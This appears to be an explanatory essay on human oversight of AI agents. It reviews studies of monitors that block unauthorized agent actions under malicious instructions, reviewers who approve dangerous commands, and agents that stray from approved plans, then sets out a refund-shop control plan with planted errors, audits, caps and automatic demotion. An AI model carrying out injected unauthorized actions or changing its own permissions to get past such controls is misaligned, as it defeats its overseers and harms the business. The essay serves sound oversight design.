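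In practice, software has to work out an action's consequences. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the program wasn't given the user's own restriction, it caught 38% of the violations that depended on earlier steps instead of 86%, and it raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning that an action looks sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's actual rule.

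The program was also tested as an automatic block, with no person involved. The block reduced the number of runs in which two small language models carried out unauthorized actions from 110 to 13, out of 240 runs with malicious instructions. The number of harmless tasks the models completed fell only from 214 to 206. When a program can recognize violations this reliably, a company should probably let it block them and ask people about the cases it can't settle.

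### Plans and questions

There is less evidence on reviewing plans. Claude Code's users often reject plans, but that doesn't show whether they catch dangerous steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But an agent can depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle, and approving the plan doesn't protect against that.

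Reviewing the work in batches can reduce this gap. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions at once. For the refund shop, a batch might be every claim from one delayed delivery. Forty similar claims look much more suspicious on one screen than spread over a day of separate prompts. Batches only suit actions that can wait or that the shop can undo.

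An agent can also stop and ask when it lacks information. The monitoring program in the consequence experiment labels an action "unknown" if its records are incomplete, rather than treating it as safe. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the records and blocked every unknown action, one agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks. They suggest passing these cases to a person with a note about what is missing. This seems a good use of that person's time, but they didn't test it on people. It also works only when the software can detect that something is missing, and it can't detect the absence of a rule that nobody has mentioned.

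### Proposals that remain mostly arguments

Mitchell and colleagues collected more than 20 measures for developers and employers. They argue for these measures but don't test them, although many draw on experiments in other fields. Several measures change how the reviewer's job is organized rather than the interface she uses. Employers could enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between tasks or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Rotating people between work with and without AI has the best support of these job changes because it resembles the simulator experiment.

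They also want a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the approval. If the refund shop judges its reviewer by the length of her queue, each careful check counts against her. The shop could instead make another manager responsible for the queue and reward the reviewer for the errors she finds. A developer who runs a coding agent for herself is both the user and the overseer, so she can't be independent of the work in this way. She may need a colleague or an automated reviewer for dangerous actions.

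Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't simply adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorize actions while it works through a plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt that remedies from 1990s flight simulators will work unchanged.

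Mitchell and colleagues point to early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If a company adds questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" to every prompt, employees might start typing the same answer each time. It makes more sense to reserve such questions for a few high-stakes decisions.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, which other developers could use to assess risks or decide which agents may work together. A certificate could stop a supplier from claiming that a level 5 agent always asks for approval. But it would describe only the agent, not the people who oversee it, so a shop could buy a certified level 4 agent to handle refunds and still have a reviewer who approves everything from habit. The certificate would also need to be renewed whenever the agent's model or tools changed.

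### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU institutions have since backed a delay to December 2027. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a refund agent would probably not be covered.

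The Act sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't specifically require a test with planted errors. A company could therefore give a trained reviewer a clear display and a stop button without finding out how many errors she misses. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but seldom address whether people can do it at each decision.

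Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to decide in advance which actions need human approval and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. This comes closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence that oversight is effective, but the framework doesn't define what counts as passing an audit or require a company to reduce an agent's autonomy if its reviewers are failing.

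Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect. As a result, he said, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, and blame falls on frontline employees instead of the officials who chose the systems. Before an agency adopts an algorithm and a plan for overseeing it, he would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the oversight works.

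One reply is that poor oversight can be improved. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis but conclude that employers should give overseers the skills, time and incentives to do the job well. Another reply is that an imperfect reviewer still stops some harm. The paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that kept 143 commands from being approved. If a company would use the agent anyway, a reviewer like this is better than none.

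But this last reply fails when the company uses the agent only because a reviewer makes it seem safe. Suppose the refund shop would limit its agent to $20 refunds if nobody reviewed them, but allows $500 refunds because someone does. The shop could then lose more money with a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors than with no reviewer. Green's demand for evidence in advance addresses this problem, and a company can meet much of that demand by planting errors before it extends the agent's permissions.

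### A plan for the refund shop

The following plan combines the best-supported measures. It uses the same invented shop, which gets 1,000 requests a week, 800 of them for less than $50 and 20 for more than $500. It assumes reviewing a proposal takes 2.4 minutes and deciding a refund by hand takes four.

Each week, someone other than the reviewer prepares ten wrong refunds that resemble the agent's real mistakes and adds them to her queue. The shop marks them in the payment system so it never pays them. After her review, she learns which ones she missed. Each refund takes 15 minutes to prepare, so the test takes about three hours a week, including the reviewer's time.

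| What the agent may do | Checks each week, besides planted errors | Hours in the original arrangement | Hours in this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | Employee decides all 1,000 | 67 | 70 |
| Propose every refund | 950 approvals; 50 decided by hand | 40 | 44 |
| Pay refunds under $50 | 150 approvals and 50 decided by hand, all for $50 or more; audit of 100 small payments | 8 | 16 |
| Pay refunds up to $500 | 50 decided by hand, including all 20 above $500; audits of 100 small payments and of 100 larger ones during a two-day hold | 2 | 14 |

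The last step of the original arrangement let the agent pay refunds of any size, with 50 audits on Fridays. Under the plan, a person still decides refunds above $500, and payments between $50 and $500 are held for two days so an audit can stop them. The payment system also enforces a daily cap. From the second step on, approval screens show the customer's earlier claims and the relevant rule, not just an amount and a reason.

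The agent has to pass a promotion gate before it may pay refunds under $50. The shop decides in advance that the test will last four weeks, which covers about 3,200 small refunds and 40 planted errors. The agent passes if the reviewer catches at least 32 of the planted errors and the agent's estimated error rate is no higher than 2%. The shop estimates that rate by dividing the error rate the reviewer recorded by the share of planted errors she caught.

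Suppose she records 29 real errors among the small refunds and catches 36 of the 40 planted ones, or 90%. The agent probably made about 32 errors, a rate of 1%. Even allowing for luck in both figures, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1.6%, so the agent passes. If she had recorded the same 29 real errors but caught only 16 of the planted ones, the agent would probably have made about 72 errors, a rate of 2.3%, and would fail both conditions.

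An error-rate limit of 2% would be too loose for larger refunds. To rule out an error rate above 0.5% on refunds between $50 and $500, the shop would need about four weeks without a recorded error. An agent that was wrong in only 0.1% of these cases would have roughly an even chance of passing this test. The shop could run a longer test that allows for an error or two, or leave the refund limit at $50.

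The plan also needs a demotion rule. If the weekly audit finds four or more errors among 100 small payments, the agent loses its permission to pay without approval and has to pass the gate again. At a true error rate of 1%, the agent would be demoted by chance about once a year. If the rate jumped to 5%, a careful audit would trigger the rule in the first week about three times in four. A change of model or of returns policy should also send the agent back a step, because its old record no longer shows how it performs.

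The demotion should happen automatically, through a setting in the payment system, because a manager with a long queue will be tempted to wait another week. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar on a small scale when it goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. There is little evidence on how such rules work in companies over months. Auditors who know that a fourth error would trigger the demotion may become reluctant to record it, so the auditor should not be responsible for the queue.

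If the reviewer catches fewer than 32 of 40 planted errors over four weeks, the shop should give her fewer cases, different work or more training, since sending her more refunds won't help. Meanwhile, someone else should recheck a sample of her recent approvals. Results from those four weeks shouldn't count towards the agent's promotion. A reviewer who really catches 90% of errors would fall below 32 only about 1.5% of the time, so a failure is worth taking seriously.

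Reducing an agent's autonomy also requires staff. When the agent loses its permission to pay small refunds, the shop needs 28 more hours of review the next week. If the shop has already dismissed the second employee or given her other work, it will have to delay refunds or rush the reviews. The shop should keep another person trained or decide in advance to let customers wait.

### Whether to take the last step

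Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, two of the researchers behind the proposals for better oversight, had argued with two colleagues in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They defined a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. Feng and colleagues cite this argument but treat autonomy as something developers can choose to suit the task.

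Even at the last step, the refund agent would not be fully autonomous in this sense, because it couldn't raise its own daily cap or give itself access to other systems. If it could, most of the plan would be useless, since the caps, audits and demotion rule all depend on permissions that the agent can't change. A company can accept this part of the argument and still let some agents act without asking first.

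The last step is hardly worth taking for the shop anyway. Letting the agent pay small refunds saves 28 hours a week, but raising the limit to $500 saves only two more, because the shop then has to audit the larger payments it used to approve. Raising the limit would save more time at higher volumes, because approvals increase with the number of requests while the audits can stay the same size. With 10,000 requests a week, the plan would take about 88 hours at the $50 limit and 24 at the $500 limit. The shop would then have a strong financial reason to take the last step, but each week's samples would cover a much smaller share of the payments.
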